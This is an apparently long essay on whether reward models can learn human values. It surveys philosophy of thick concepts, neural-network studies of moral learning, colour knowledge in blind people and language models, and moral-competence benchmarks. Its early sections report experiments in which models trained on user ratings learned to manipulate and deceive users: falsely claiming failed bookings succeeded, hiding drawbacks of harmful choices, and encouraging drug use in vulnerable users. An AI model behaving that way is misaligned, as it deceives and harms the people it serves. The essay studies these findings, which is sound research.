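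A frozen model can still reward an AI for changing people. Carroll and colleagues describe Derek, who wants above all to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. A model frozen on Derek's original wishes rewards an AI for pushing him into poetry and keeping him there, however miserable he becomes. If developers had instead trained the model after Bob became a conspiracy theorist, it would reward the AI for drawing him back into conspiracy theories whenever he recovered. Regular retraining may not solve this, since Bob would keep asking for more conspiracy theories.

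Retraining also matches the flexible reading only loosely. On that reading, people's responses in a situation determine what is good there. This doesn't imply that we should bring about situations in which people are easy to please. That extra step comes from adding up scores from different times and training a system to maximise the total.

Neither model represents the difference between better responses and merely different ones. If the news example kept all its numbers, but the reports were catchy songs and the angry pieces were difficult music that people learn to love, the change would look like an education. The retrained model would still reward it and the frozen model would still oppose it, for the same numerical reasons. Carroll and colleagues make the same point about Bob, whose story they can retell so that the influence seems desirable without changing the mathematics. To make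 a model treat the two cases differently, a developer has to give it information about how the change happened and whether that kind of change is an improvement.

Carroll and colleagues compared eight possible goals for an AI whose users can change, including satisfying a person's initial, current or final preferences. Each one either allowed bad influence in some example or was too cautious to be useful. The most cautious rule lets the AI take an action only if every version of the person it could bring about would prefer that action to the AI doing nothing. In Bob's case, the rule allows the AI only to do nothing. It would probably also forbid much teaching, because some students would be glad to have stayed as they were.

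### Training on users' ratings

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024) tests the effects of training a language model directly on users' ratings. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training, and had other language models play the users and rate its answers. They trained the model on its best-rated and worst-rated conversations, collected ratings of the updated model, and repeated the process. The experiment covered 28 kinds of situation and about 128,000 opening prompts.

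The part closest to the news example involved simulated users who were unsure whether to do something harmful, such as try smoking. Those who did it enjoyed it at first and gave higher ratings later in the conversation. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, and many more users went ahead. In another part, a booking tool failed where the user couldn't see it, and the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded.

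The researchers also tested therapy-like conversations in which only 2 per cent of users would reward harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users from their descriptions and encouraged them in habits such as drug use, while giving everyone else sensible advice. It scored no worse than the original model on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language. A model can therefore treat people very differently depending on their tastes without this showing up in its average scores.

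Adding ordinary safety data did little to prevent the harm, even when it made up 75 per cent of the training data. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data stopped the assistant from lying about bookings, but the assistant then learned to talk users out of booking at all. Williams and colleagues found similar harmful behaviour after training Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

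The main weakness is that the users were simulated, and the researchers decided in advance what those users would reward. Williams and colleagues concede that the setup where users enjoy the harmful choice is unrealistic. The results show that a chatbot trained this way can learn to find and exploit such users if they exist, but not how common they are or whether a chatbot can change anyone's tastes for long.

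The 2025 experiments on sycophancy by Myra Cheng and colleagues fill part of this gap, because real people preferred flattering answers that had changed their judgement. But that judgement was about who was right in a particular conflict, and people can misjudge their own case without changing their view of how others should behave.

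## Can someone who does not share a value apply its concept to new cases?

A reward model has to apply people's standards to cases nobody has judged. Developers hope it can learn to do this from examples, as a child who has heard adults call a few dozen things cruel can usually recognise cruelty in a new story. But in "Non-Cognitivism and Rule-Following" (1981), McDowell argued that someone who doesn't share a value may be unable to see what the examples have in common, and so may not know how to apply the concept to new cases.

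Most of the examples in this debate are thick concepts, which convey more about a thing than that it is good or bad. Kirchin (2017), in *Thick Evaluation*, gives the example of an imaginary woman, Maddy. If someone calls her bad, we learn that the speaker disapproves of her, and if someone calls her wicked, we also learn something about how she tends to act. "Bad" is a thin concept, while "wicked", "cruel", "kind" and "tactful" are thick ones.

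### McDowell's argument from supervenience

Roberts (2011), in *Shapelessness and the Thick*, explains that McDowell was arguing against Mackie and R. M. Hare. He took both to think that a person who calls an act cruel detects some neutral feature of the act and also takes a negative attitude to it. If they were right, someone who lacked the attitude could still learn to detect the feature, and could then pick out cruel acts as well as anyone. McDowell doubted that there had to be such a feature. His argument runs roughly as follows:

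1. Value supervenes on the non-evaluative facts. In other words, two things can't differ in value unless they also differ in some other way.
2. Even so, the things a value term applies to may have nothing in common that anyone could recognise without using value terms.
3. Someone who had only non-evaluative descriptions to go on could apply the term to new cases only by finding a common feature of this kind.
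4. So someone who had only non-evaluative descriptions to go on might be unable to apply the term to new cases.

Blackburn named the idea in premise 2 "shapelessness". Väyrynen's *Shapelessness in Context* quotes examples that make it plausible. Margaret Little points out that someone can be cruel by kicking a dog, teasing a sensitive person or forgetting a party invitation. It is hard to find a neutral description that fits all three but excludes a spinal tap, which hurts but isn't cruel. In Kirchin's example, refusing to share chocolate with a young child who badly wants it might be cruel. Refusing can be kind if the chocolate would rot her teeth, but sharing may be kinder after all if someone has just hurt her feelings. Each change in the verdict comes with a change in the facts, as premise 1 requires, but the facts that could change the verdict seem endless.

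McDowell claims only that there may be no common feature. Väyrynen and Roberts both point out that he saw himself as removing the prejudice that a neutral classification must underlie every value term. Anyone who uses his argument to show that a network can't learn to apply "cruel" must also give a reason to think that "cruel" is shapeless.

### Meanings and extensions

Alexander Miller and Väyrynen distinguish two claims that shapelessness could mean. The first, about meaning, is that someone can understand "cruel" without knowing any neutral description that fits all cruel acts. The second, about extension, is that cruel acts have no neutral feature in common.

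The claim about meaning can be true when the claim about extension is false, since people can understand "water" without knowing that water is H2O. Väyrynen's deliberately crude example for value is the theory that everything good in itself is pleasant, which could be true even if "good" doesn't mean "pleasant". If it were true, goodness would have a neutral shape that nobody could discover by thinking about the word.

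Only the claim about extension seriously threatens a reward model, because a network doesn't learn by reflecting on what words mean. If cruel acts share a hidden neutral feature, a network might find it from examples, as chemists found the composition of water. But McDowell's argument is mostly about what it takes to understand a term, so it supports the claim about meaning much better than the claim about extension. Miller thinks McDowell conflated the two claims.

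Roberts draws a related distinction between what is impossible for an outsider and what is merely very hard. On one analysis she considers, tactful acts do share a set of neutral properties, but the meaning of "tactful" specifies only the general kind of property, such as having to do with other people's feelings. An outsider who made no value judgements could work out the rest, but would be very unlikely to. This possibility may matter little in practice for a human observer, but it could matter a lot for a network whose training text describes more tactful and tactless behaviour than anyone could read in a lifetime. The network also wouldn't have to put the pattern into words. As Väyrynen explains, a pattern too complex for human language or thought would still be a shape, so complexity alone doesn't make a concept shapeless.

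### Why there might have to be a pattern

Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith reject premise 2 in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000). They begin with how neutral information changes moral judgements. Someone learns that an act broke a promise and thinks it was wrong. They decide it was right when they learn that breaking the promise saved a life, then return to thinking it was wrong when they learn that many more people died as a result.

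*Shapelessness and predication supervenience* (Tsu, 2012) sets out the rest of Jackson, Pettit and Smith's case. People learn a term like "right" from a finite number of examples, yet they can apply it to acts they have never come across. The three philosophers think the best explanation is that right acts share a pattern, which people pick up from the examples even if they can't describe it.

The pattern doesn't have to be a single feature. Wittgenstein famously argued that games have nothing in common except being games, and are linked only by overlapping similarities. Four examples show how this could work:

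| Game | Players compete | Uses a ball | One person plays alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Yes | No | No |
| Tennis | Yes | Yes | No |
| Bouncing a ball against a wall | No | Yes | Yes |
| Patience, a card game | No | No | Yes |

No column has a "yes" for every game. But Jackson, Pettit and Smith would say that all four games share a disjunctive feature, which is a feature made by joining others with "or". Each involves competition, a ball or a lone player. This feature is much too broad, since it also covers lawsuits and solitary walks. A version that covered all games and nothing else would be far longer, and they accept that the pattern may be enormously complex.

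They also argue that words apply to things because of how those things are, which is why people who defend abortion have to explain why they oppose infanticide. They say that if right acts shared no pattern when described in neutral terms, it would be incredible that people can apply one word to all of them and to nothing else.

Tsu replies that this argument combines two ideas. One is that if two things are alike in their neutral features, the same word should apply to both unless there is a good reason for it not to. The other is that if two things are unlike, the same word should *not* apply to both without a good reason. Shapelessness conflicts only with the second idea, which is much less obvious. For example, people use the word "jade" for two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, which differ in structure and chemical composition. Tsu adds that whether two things count as alike depends on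 how we measure similarity, and that Jackson, Pettit and Smith haven't said which measure they mean.

Jade shows that people can use a word consistently without a single underlying nature to guide them. But it is a poor model for cruelty, because an outsider could learn to identify jade with two chemical tests. The example is more useful for new cases. Suppose geologists found a third stone that looked like jade and carved just as well. It would fail both tests, but carvers might well start calling it jade, and an outsider who knew what they valued in jade would be better able to predict this than one who knew only the tests.

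### How people learn without a common feature

Tsu also collects objections to the claim that people's competence with a word shows there is a pattern to learn. Jay Garfield argues that a pattern would have to be short and clear for people to learn it, and nobody has produced a convincing one even for "game". Eleanor Rosch's experiments suggest that people learn typical examples instead. People take longer to identify a penguin as a bird than to identify a robin as one, which would be odd if they were checking both for a feature that all birds share. John Horty explains competence by defaults, which are generalisations that allow exceptions. If we hear that Tweety is a bird, we infer that it flies, but we withdraw the inference if we learn that Tweety is a penguin.

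These objections make competence weaker evidence of a pattern, but they don't show that there is no pattern. All birds, including penguins, share an ancestry, even if people learn to recognise birds from examples such as robins. A learner who compares new acts with typical cases of cruelty must use some measure of similarity. If that measure uses only neutral features, then being close enough to the typical cases is itself a neutral pattern, though perhaps a very complicated one.

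Tsu's last objection, which draws on McDowell, is that the pattern Jackson, Pettit and Smith are looking for may lie in the people who respond to the acts, and the acts themselves may share nothing. Suppose Anna loves a dozen songs because each reminds her of summers at her grandmother's house. Someone who studied only the recordings might find no pattern in them and guess badly whether she would love a thirteenth. They could guess much better if they knew about the summers, even if they liked none of the songs.

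Tsu gives an example involving filial piety, the respect that children owe their parents in Chinese tradition. A grown man puts on colourful clothes and dances for his aged parents. Someone from outside the tradition could watch this several times, notice everything the performances have in common, and still not know why anyone would call it piety. To apply the concept elsewhere, they would have to learn how people in the tradition see the relationship between parents and children.

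If the pattern does lie in the responders, then cruel acts have something in common, since people like us respond to all of them as cruel. Whether this shared feature is neutral depends on how we describe the responses. Väyrynen notes that shapelessness would follow from any account on which nobody can describe the relevant responses and conditions without value terms. McDowell's is such an account because it refers to the responses that things merit. Lewis's account, which refers to what people would want to want after vividly imagining something, seems to give all valuable things a neutral feature, though nobody could find it by examining only the things themselves.

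### Shapelessness outside ethics

Väyrynen argues that even if value terms have no neutral shape, this tells us little about value, because the same is true of many other words. Philosophers have notoriously struggled to define "horse" or "red" in independent terms. It also seems impossible to say which things are painful without some understanding of pain. Biologists who study the structure of living things have a similar problem, since a structure can keep its role in an animal's development even when the genes underneath it change. If cruelty can't be defined without mentioning cruelty, this suggests at most that cruelty can't be reduced to something else.

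McDowell could accept much of this. He thought that even continuing a series of numbers depends on inclinations that people acquire in training, and that no one can fully describe the practice from outside it. Väyrynen replies that this view is highly controversial, and that most philosophers who appeal to shapelessness show no sign of wanting to commit to it.

Väyrynen's comparison is encouraging for anyone who wants a network to learn value terms. Image classifiers can recognise horses in new photographs without having been given a definition of a horse, so the lack of a definition doesn't by itself stop a network from applying a term to new cases. But horses are probably an easy case because they look alike, whereas kicking a dog looks nothing like forgetting an invitation. "Painful" is a closer comparison. What hurts an animal depends on its nervous system, so a learner who studied only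 heat, pressure and sharp edges would often be wrong about a new species. As with Anna's songs, the learner would also need to study the animal that feels the pain.

Väyrynen also argues that many value terms have a neutral shape once the context is clear. What counts as old is different for a redwood and a bumblebee, and what counts as selfish also varies with context. Suppose that, in some context, a person is selfish if they prefer a benefit for themselves to one at least ten units larger for someone else. All selfish preferences in that context then have something in common that anyone can grasp without the concept of selfishness. A hiring committee may decide that a good philosopher needs clarity and originality above all, and rigour to a lesser extent. Väyrynen thinks this gives the committee's use of "good philosopher" a shape too.

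Labelling instructions for reward models are often meant to settle the context in this way, by listing the qualities of a good answer and ranking them by priority. This works well if the qualities are neutral, like the size of a benefit. It helps less if they are described in value terms such as "clear", "rigorous" or "respectful", because the labeller still has to decide which answers those terms fit.

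### An observer who does not hold the value

According to Premise 3, an outsider could apply a value concept to new cases only by finding a neutral feature that the examples share. The philosopher Bernard Williams described another way in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985). He thought an observer could follow, and even anticipate, a community's use of a value term without holding the value. But the observer would have to see in imagination why the term mattered to the people who used it, and couldn't learn it as a label for an odd collection of neutral features. Roberts reports that Williams first heard the underlying idea from Iris Murdoch and Philippa Foot in a seminar in the 1950s. They suggested that people might be unable to pick up a value concept unless they shared the interest behind it, which Williams's observer does only in imagination.

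A historian who thinks duelling was barbaric, but has spent years reading the letters of nineteenth-century officers, may be able to tell which insults an officer would have felt bound to answer with a challenge. She could probably make a good guess about an insult that arrived by telegram, even if none of the letters mentions one. She would ask what the officers cared about, such as whether other people had seen the insult and whether ignoring it would look like fear.

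The historian needed more than neutral descriptions to learn this. The letters are full of words like "coward" and "gentleman", and they record how people reacted as well as what happened. Her skill at applying the concept also depends on the officers having applied it correctly. Väyrynen points out that people can be wrong about what their own value terms apply to. If the officers were sometimes wrong about what honour required, the historian would predict their mistakes along with their correct judgments, just as a human simulator reports a diamond when the picture of it is faked.

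### Dancy's suggestion and Guarini's networks

Jackson, Pettit and Smith argued against moral particularism, which plays down the role of principles in morality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* suggests Aristotle as the forefather of particularism, because he held that moral generalisations are true only "for the most part". Dancy, the best-known modern particularist, thinks that a feature that counts in favour of one act may count against another. In *Can a Particularist Learn the Difference Between Right and Wrong?* (1999), he denied that learning from examples requires a kind of similarity that only a believer in principles could accept. He also suggested that neural networks might show how someone could learn right from wrong without moral rules.

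The philosopher Marcello Guarini followed up the suggestion with very small networks. Wallach (2007), in *Artificial Moral Agents (AMAs)*, describes an early one, which Guarini trained on 22 cases. He labelled "Jack kills Jill; innocent lives are saved" permissible, for example, and "Jack kills Jill; Jack makes lots of money" impermissible. The network sorted 38 new cases relatively well, but it could pick up a bias for or against one sex if the training cases for Jack and Jill didn't match. It also couldn't state a principle or give a reason for its verdicts.

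In 2013 Guarini reported results from a network trained on 59 cases and tested on 267. Each case combined an agent, a victim, an act (killing or allowing to die) and a motive or consequence. The network received each case one phrase at a time and represented it with 24 internal units. Guarini found that training went much better when the network had to output a verdict on each part of a case as it arrived, not just on the whole case.

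Some of the cases came from Judith Jarvis Thomson's argument about abortion. Thomson imagines that kidnappers have connected you to a famous violinist who will die unless he uses your kidneys for nine months. She argues that you may disconnect yourself, and that abortion after rape is similar enough to be permissible too. Guarini trained the network to classify letting someone die to escape an imposed burden as permissible, and killing someone for the same reason as impermissible. After training on four cases of each kind, the network gave the intended verdict on all 33 new cases of each kind.

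Guarini then examined how the network represented the cases internally. The network classed one case of killing to escape a burden as impermissible, but by a statistical measure of distance, its representation of that case was closer to the permissible cases than to the impermissible ones. He also tested the features separately. The network classed a case as impermissible when the input said only that one person killed the other. When he replaced the verb with a meaningless input and kept the escape from a burden, the network classed the case as permissible.

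From this Guarini concluded that each feature pushed the verdict in a consistent direction. Killing counted against an act, escaping a burden counted in its favour, and the verdict depended on which weighed more. He calls a rule of this kind a contributory standard. He argued that if features had no such tendencies, a learner would have to store every case separately and couldn't judge new ones. This counts against the most extreme forms of particularism. Dancy's own view is more moderate, because it lets a feature have a default tendency that the context can reverse. Guarini thinks contributory standards can serve much of the same purpose as these defaults. His 2010 paper, *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition*, had already used similar networks to question Dancy's suggestion.

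The experiments are less relevant to McDowell's argument than to Dancy's. The test cases only recombined phrases from the network's training, so they included no new kind of case, such as forgetting an invitation. Someone who already cared about morality had also chosen those phrases, which described revenge, imposed burdens and suffering innocents rather than the weather or the colour of Jack's coat. McDowell's outsider has to work out which features matter without that help.

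### What the argument implies for language models

A language model's training text also gives it information that McDowell's outsider lacks, including many value words, people's reasons for using them, and descriptions of apologies, tears and awkward silences. Most reward models are built from language models, so premise 3 doesn't describe their situation. For example, if a user writes that a colleague "taunted" someone, the model can connect this with cruelty without finding a neutral feature that all cruel acts share.

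One could object that, to a network, "cruel" is only a string of characters, and where people write it is a neutral fact. This seems right, but if the neutral facts include what people say about acts, they contain a great deal of evidence about how people respond to those acts. A network can learn from that evidence even if the acts themselves have nothing in common. In that respect it is more like the historian with her letters than like someone who studies only the acts. This is consistent with shapelessness, and it gives the network another way to reach the right answer if premise 2 is true.

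Delphi, an early research model from 2021, learned from the moral judgements of American crowd workers and could judge acts that probably nobody had judged before. Nautilus' *AI Is Already Making Moral Choices for Us. Now What?* reports that Delphi classed beating up an ocelot for toys as wrong. Human raters accepted 92.1 per cent of its answers, against 52.3 per cent for GPT-3. But it made mistakes that no sensible person would make. According to the University of Wisconsin-Madison's *Can a Machine Learn Morality?*, the psychologist Joseph Austerweil asked Delphi whether he should kill one person to save 100 others, and its answer was yes. When he changed the number to 101, its answer was no.

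That mistake shows that Delphi failed to learn a simple pattern, but it is not evidence for shapelessness. Anyone who accepts killing one person to save 100 will accept it to save 101, and the rule behind this is easy to state in neutral terms. Evidence for shapelessness would have to come from cases where people who share a value agree on the answer, but the answer is hard to predict from their words or their past responses.

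Cases unlike any that people have judged may be rare, because people have written about so much. Suppose someone invents a device that records dreams, and a man plays one of his wife's dreams to his friends without asking her. Nobody has judged this before, but a model could compare it with reading out her diary, which most people would call a betrayal, or with repeating a funny thing she said in her sleep, which many would not. If the comparisons support different verdicts, the model has to determine which one matters more. McDowell would say that this requires understanding why people value trust. A model that had learned a lot about what people want from a marriage might still get the answer right, as Williams's observer could.

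If value terms are shapeless, a model should fail most often where past words and responses give the least guidance, and people who share the value should still agree about those cases. If they don't agree, there may be no correct answer. But such failures wouldn't prove that value terms are shapeless, since a model that had learned only part of a very complex pattern would probably fail in similar places.

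A more direct test would put a network in the position of McDowell's outsider. Researchers could train it from scratch on descriptions of acts that leave out value words and people's reactions, with labels showing which acts people call cruel. If the network then labeled new kinds of act correctly, that would suggest that Jackson, Pettit and Smith are right about the pattern. Failure would be harder to interpret, because a larger network might still find the pattern. Neutral descriptions would also be hard to write, because the writers would have to choose which facts to include and would probably choose the ones that matter to people who care about cruelty.

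## What grasping a value concept takes beyond sorting cases correctly

A network could correctly sort cruel acts from other acts and still lack the concept of cruelty. A sniffer dog can pick out suitcases that contain explosives, but it doesn't know that explosives can destroy a plane, and few people would say it has the concept of an explosive. People who have a concept can usually do more than identify the things it applies to. Philosophers disagree about how much more a learner must be able to do.

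### Inferences, reasons and responses

Suppose Tom imitates a colleague's stammer at her leaving party, and everyone laughs except her. Someone with the concept of cruelty can infer from the cruelty of the joke that it probably hurt the colleague, that Tom owes her an apology, and that the laughter doesn't excuse him. A filter that only flags cruel messages can't draw these conclusions, however accurately it flags them.

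People can also draw the right conclusions from a verdict they reached in the wrong way. Nina decides whether acts are cruel by asking her brother, who is always right. She knows that Tom should apologise, but if someone asks what was cruel about the joke, she can say only that her brother called it cruel. Nina arguably has the concept, since she understands what her brother tells her. The philosopher Tyler Burge argued in 1979 that people who partly misunderstand arthritis can still have the concept, because they rely on others who know better. But Nina grasps cruelty less well than someone who responds to the colleague's humiliation, even if that person can't put the reason into words. A nurse, for example, may see at once that a remark was cruel but struggle to explain why.

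Someone who judges for good reasons may still not know that the concept is tied to human responses. A child may call a cheese disgusting because of its smell, and think adults who enjoy it are wrong about the cheese, as they could be about its weight. If cruelty is response-dependent, a full grasp of it might include knowing this. But requiring an explicit belief that it is response-dependent would be too demanding. Pettit allows that people can use "red" without knowing any biconditional, and Cuneo, who thinks moral qualities are like shape, surely knows what cruelty is. A more reasonable requirement is that people treat some responses as misleading. For example, a guest might doubt her verdict on Tom when she remembers that she was already angry with him.

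### The inverted-commas speaker and the amoralist

A person could do all of this and feel nothing about Tom's joke. R. M. Hare thought that someone who sincerely judges that he ought to do something will be disposed to do it. In *The Language of Morals* (1952), he explained some apparent exceptions as an "inverted commas" use of moral words. A teenager who says "I know, I ought to write to Granny" but has no intention of writing may only mean that his family calls this a duty.

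The amoralist, who agrees that lying to his aunt is wrong but doesn't care, is a harder case for Hare. David Brink argued in the 1980s that we can easily imagine such a person, and that the amoralist's judgement may be sincere. Internalism is the view that a sincere moral judgement must motivate the person who makes it, and externalism is the denial of that view.

The amoralist and the inverted-commas speaker can look alike, since neither acts on what he says. But the amoralist can disagree with everyone else. He might notice that his society treats its servants cruelly, although nobody else thinks so, and still do nothing. The inverted-commas speaker can't make this judgement, because he uses "cruel" to mean whatever those people call cruel. In this respect he resembles a human simulator, which predicts what people would say. A network that tracked cruelty itself but had no motivation would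 be more like the amoralist.

In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Michael Smith defends a form of internalism using an example about colour. He imagines someone blind from birth who applies colour words reliably because a machine gives him information about surfaces through his skin. Some philosophers would say he has mastered colour words, while others would say mastery requires colour experience. Both sides accept that he is reliable, so his reliability doesn't settle the matter. Smith concludes that the amoralist's reliable use of moral words doesn't show that he makes real moral judgements either.

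On Smith's own version, someone who judges an act right will be motivated to do it unless she is practically irrational. This allows for a depressed woman who knows she ought to visit a friend in hospital but can't feel any wish to go. Smith supports this view with the example of a good person whose motivation normally changes when she changes her mind about which party it is right to vote for. An externalist can explain the change by saying that she wants to do whatever is right, but Smith objects that good people care directly about things like justice and their friends' welfare. The objection seems overstated, since someone unsure which party's policies are fair may sensibly want to vote the right way, whichever it is.

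The motivational requirement is even less plausible for thick concepts such as cruelty. A sadist has to recognise cruelty in order to enjoy it, and recognising it attracts him rather than deterring him. So people may have to be motivated to do something in order to judge sincerely that they *ought* to do it, but they don't seem to need any motivation to avoid cruelty in order to recognise it.

### What people blind from birth know about colour

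Smith's machine is imaginary, but psychologists have studied how much real people learn about colour without seeing it. A team at Johns Hopkins University that included Marina Bedny found that people born blind, like sighted people, understand that two bananas are likely to be the same colour, and why. That takes an inference from what kind of thing a banana is, which a memorised list of colours wouldn't supply. The finding counts against what the US National Eye Institute (2021) describes as a common view since Locke, that a blind person could learn that tomatoes are red but would miss any deeper understanding of colour.

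Many blind people also know that red is closer to orange than to green, and that colours form a circle, according to *Consensus Paper*, a review of research on abstract concepts. *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?* (Barilari, de Heering and colleagues, 2018) found that people blind from an early age judged red to be heavier than yellow, as sighted people do, though less strongly.

This knowledge has limits. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* describes a study in which most blind participants could accurately name the colours of fruits and vegetables but didn't use colour to group the foods. *Entropy in Semantic Memory Navigation in Blind and Sighted Individuals* (2026) reports earlier evidence that blind people categorise colours much less consistently than sighted people, in ways that seem to depend on their experience with colour words.

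These findings also show that the requirements don't have to be met in a fixed order. A blind person can't sort tomatoes by sight but can draw many of the right inferences about their colour. The sniffer dog can sort what it smells but can't draw such inferences about it.

### How closely language models match human colour judgements

Language models are a more extreme test, because they can learn about colour from text without the other senses that blind people have. Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, asked GPT models how similar pairs of colours were. They gave each colour as a hex code, a six-character code for the amounts of red, green and blue light on a screen. GPT-4's ratings correlated at 0.89 with human ratings of 14 colours, and a map of its ratings reproduced the colour wheel.

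GPT-4 had also learned from images, but Marjieh and colleagues credit its success to better training on text, because it improved on earlier models by about as much for musical pitch as for colour. It was less accurate at naming colours. For example, "turquoise" was its most common answer for 46 of 330 colour samples, but people's most common answer for only 15.

A high correlation can hide important differences, since it may show only that a model puts reds near reds and blues near blues. Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2023), in *Gromov-Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences*, used a stricter test. They collected similarity ratings for 93 colours from 426 people with typical colour vision and 257 with red-green colour blindness. They removed the colour labels and had an algorithm match two sets of ratings using only the pattern of similarities.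 If the patterns are alike in detail, the algorithm should match each colour with itself. Random matching would get about 1 per cent of the colours right.

| Compared with people who have typical colour vision | Correlation | Colours matched correctly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.77 | 91.4% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.62 | 11.8% |
| CIELAB, a standard measure of colour difference | 0.71 | 4.3% |
| People with red-green colour blindness | 0.57 | 7.5% |

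By this measure, GPT-4's ratings matched those of typical viewers far better than colour-blind people's did, although colour-blind people see colours and GPT-4 was given codes. So matching the pattern of people's judgements is different from having the experiences behind them.

*Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models* (Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo, 2026) measured whether five small models trained only on text represent colour descriptions as similar when the colours look similar. The match was weak. It was best in the early layers, and for ordinary colour descriptions it had fallen by about 80 per cent by the final layer. Yet a simple classifier that read an early layer of one model could tell warm colours from cool ones 96.7 per cent of the time.

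This doesn't contradict the results for GPT-4, a different model that was answering direct questions about codes. Many of the descriptions in the newer study were also fanciful, such as "garden's darkest night". At its peak, the match was three to four times as strong for descriptions that contained a basic colour word. Still, the results suggest that a model can have useful information about colour without organising colours as people see them.

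*Telling Is Not Seeing* (2026) tested whether models that accept images could respond as colour-blind people do. The models had to arrange 15 coloured caps by hue, which colour-blind people do in characteristic ways. When the researchers altered the colours to show what a colour-blind person sees, the models produced the right kind of ordering in 54 to 59 of 60 trials. Telling a model that it was colour-blind worked much less well. The paper describes these answers as reciting "part of a textbook", and knowing facts about how colour-blind people respond was not enough for the models to reproduce those responses.

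### What this implies about value

If people and models can learn this much about colour without seeing it, a model could probably learn a great deal about cruelty without feeling anything. Value may even be easier than colour to learn from text in one respect, because people rarely argue one another into seeing something as red, but they constantly give reasons for calling things cruel and write many of them down.

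Matching people's judgements may not be enough. Typical viewers set the standard for colour, but Wright argued that typical people may be poor judges of morality. Blind people and language models learn about colour from people who can see. A model that learns about value from text similarly relies on people having responded well to things.

The colour results also leave open whether a model has responses of its own. To continue a story about a frightened child, a language model needs some way of representing fear. Finding such a representation would show that the model can distinguish fear from anger, but not that it is afraid. The representation would be more relevant if it also changed what the model did when nobody in the text was afraid, for example by making it more cautious. That would show something that works like a response, though not that the model feels anything. The caution would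 also have to be a response to danger, rather than to something unrelated such as the length of the prompt.

*Would ChatGPT Let Me Eat My Dead Dog?* suggests that models' moral judgements don't reliably guide what they do. The study used stories about acts that break a taboo but harm nobody. As with people, how wrong the models judged an act to be depended on how much they said it bothered them, not on how harmful they thought it was. GPT-5 consistently condemned the acts but often helped when asked to make them easier to carry out. It always refused in a comparison case where the intent was openly malicious. This looks like the amoralist's behaviour, but people who do have moral concerns often disapprove of something harmless and help anyway because they think the choice belongs to someone else. A chatbot may have learned to do the same.

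### Moral performance and moral competence

*A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (Haas, Bridgers and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) distinguishes moral performance, producing morally appropriate answers, from moral competence, producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. Nina's moral performance is excellent, but she lacks competence in this sense because she only repeats what her brother says.

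Haas and colleagues describe an obstacle to testing for competence that they call the facsimile problem. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that it is hard to tell whether a model is reasoning about a moral problem or reproducing patterns from its training data. That data includes most of the standard moral dilemmas along with discussions of the answers, so answering one of these dilemmas well is weak evidence of competence.

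One kind of test that Haas and colleagues propose uses cases that models are unlikely to have seen and in which the familiar answer is wrong, according to the UAB Reporter (2026), a university news site. Their example involves artificial insemination and a family in which a father is also a half-brother. A model that relied on familiar patterns might condemn this as incest, even though no relatives had sex.

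Another kind of test changes one detail at a time. Lying to a spouse is usually wrong but may be fine if it protects a surprise party, while the day of the week makes no difference. A competent model should change its verdict when the party is added but not when the day changes. Researchers should also vary the question's format, because models have sometimes given opposite answers to the same question depending on whether it was multiple choice. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) adds that failing a test doesn't prove that a model lacks an ability, since the required format may have kept the model from showing it.

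Haas and colleagues also point out that moral norms vary between cultures, and no test can settle which norms a model should follow. Joshua May, a co-author of the paper, told the UAB Reporter that he doesn't think current systems are morally competent, though future ones might be.

This definition of competence requires judging for the right reasons, but it doesn't require being motivated by them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* notes that some people reserve the term for agents capable of motivation, responsibility and concern for others. By that standard, current models aren't competent, and better scores on moral tests wouldn't change this.

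### The claim that language models already grasp morality

Pock, Ye and Moore (2023), in *LLMs grasp morality in concept*, take a much more generous view and conclude that large language models already grasp values "in concept". On their theory, a concept consists of its links to other things, so the concept of fairness is made up of everything that fairness means and everything that means fairness. These links differ between people and conflict with one another, and together they form a value's social meaning. Pock and colleagues think a model grasps this meaning because it approximates the whole body of written text, and people settle what values mean mostly in language. In their view, RLHF then narrows this grasp to the values of whoever trains the model.

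This describes well how much a language model knows before anyone trains it on ratings. It explains why a model can draw so many of the right inferences about fairness, including ones that different traditions would draw. But the theory makes too little allowance for people's moral views being mistaken. Pock and colleagues imagine a model that says there is nothing wrong with helping a friend spread fake news. They suggest that, before correcting this as an error, we might read it as evidence of a moral system that exists in society. It may well be, but people who share that system could still be wrong. A model that could only describe the moral systems people have would be like Hare's inverted-commas speaker.

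### Scoring models on their moral reasoning

Most tests of moral competence have checked whether models' verdicts match human judgements. *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar) criticises this focus. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) also assesses whether models pick out the relevant features of a case, weigh them appropriately and notice when they need more information.

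Chiu, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *MoReBench*, applied this approach on a large scale. They recruited 53 people with expertise in moral philosophy to write criteria for good reasoning about 1,000 moral dilemmas. There were more than 23,000 criteria, each with a weight for its importance. Another language model then checked which criteria each model's reasoning met. On average, 14 models from 2025 met these shares:

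| What the criteria cover | Share met |
|---|---|
| Avoiding harmful advice | 81.1% |
| Clear reasoning | 53.6% |
| Identifying relevant considerations | 52.7% |
| Helpful guidance | 50.1% |
| Weighing considerations against one another | 47.9% |

The models were much better at avoiding harmful advice than at weighing considerations, as one would expect if their training had emphasised acceptable answers. But the low scores are hard to interpret. Experts wrote answers of about 500 words to 30 of the dilemmas. These were meant to be high-quality, but their overall scores on the benchmark averaged only 0.53 to 0.55 out of a possible 1, so a good answer evidently doesn't have to mention everything on the list.

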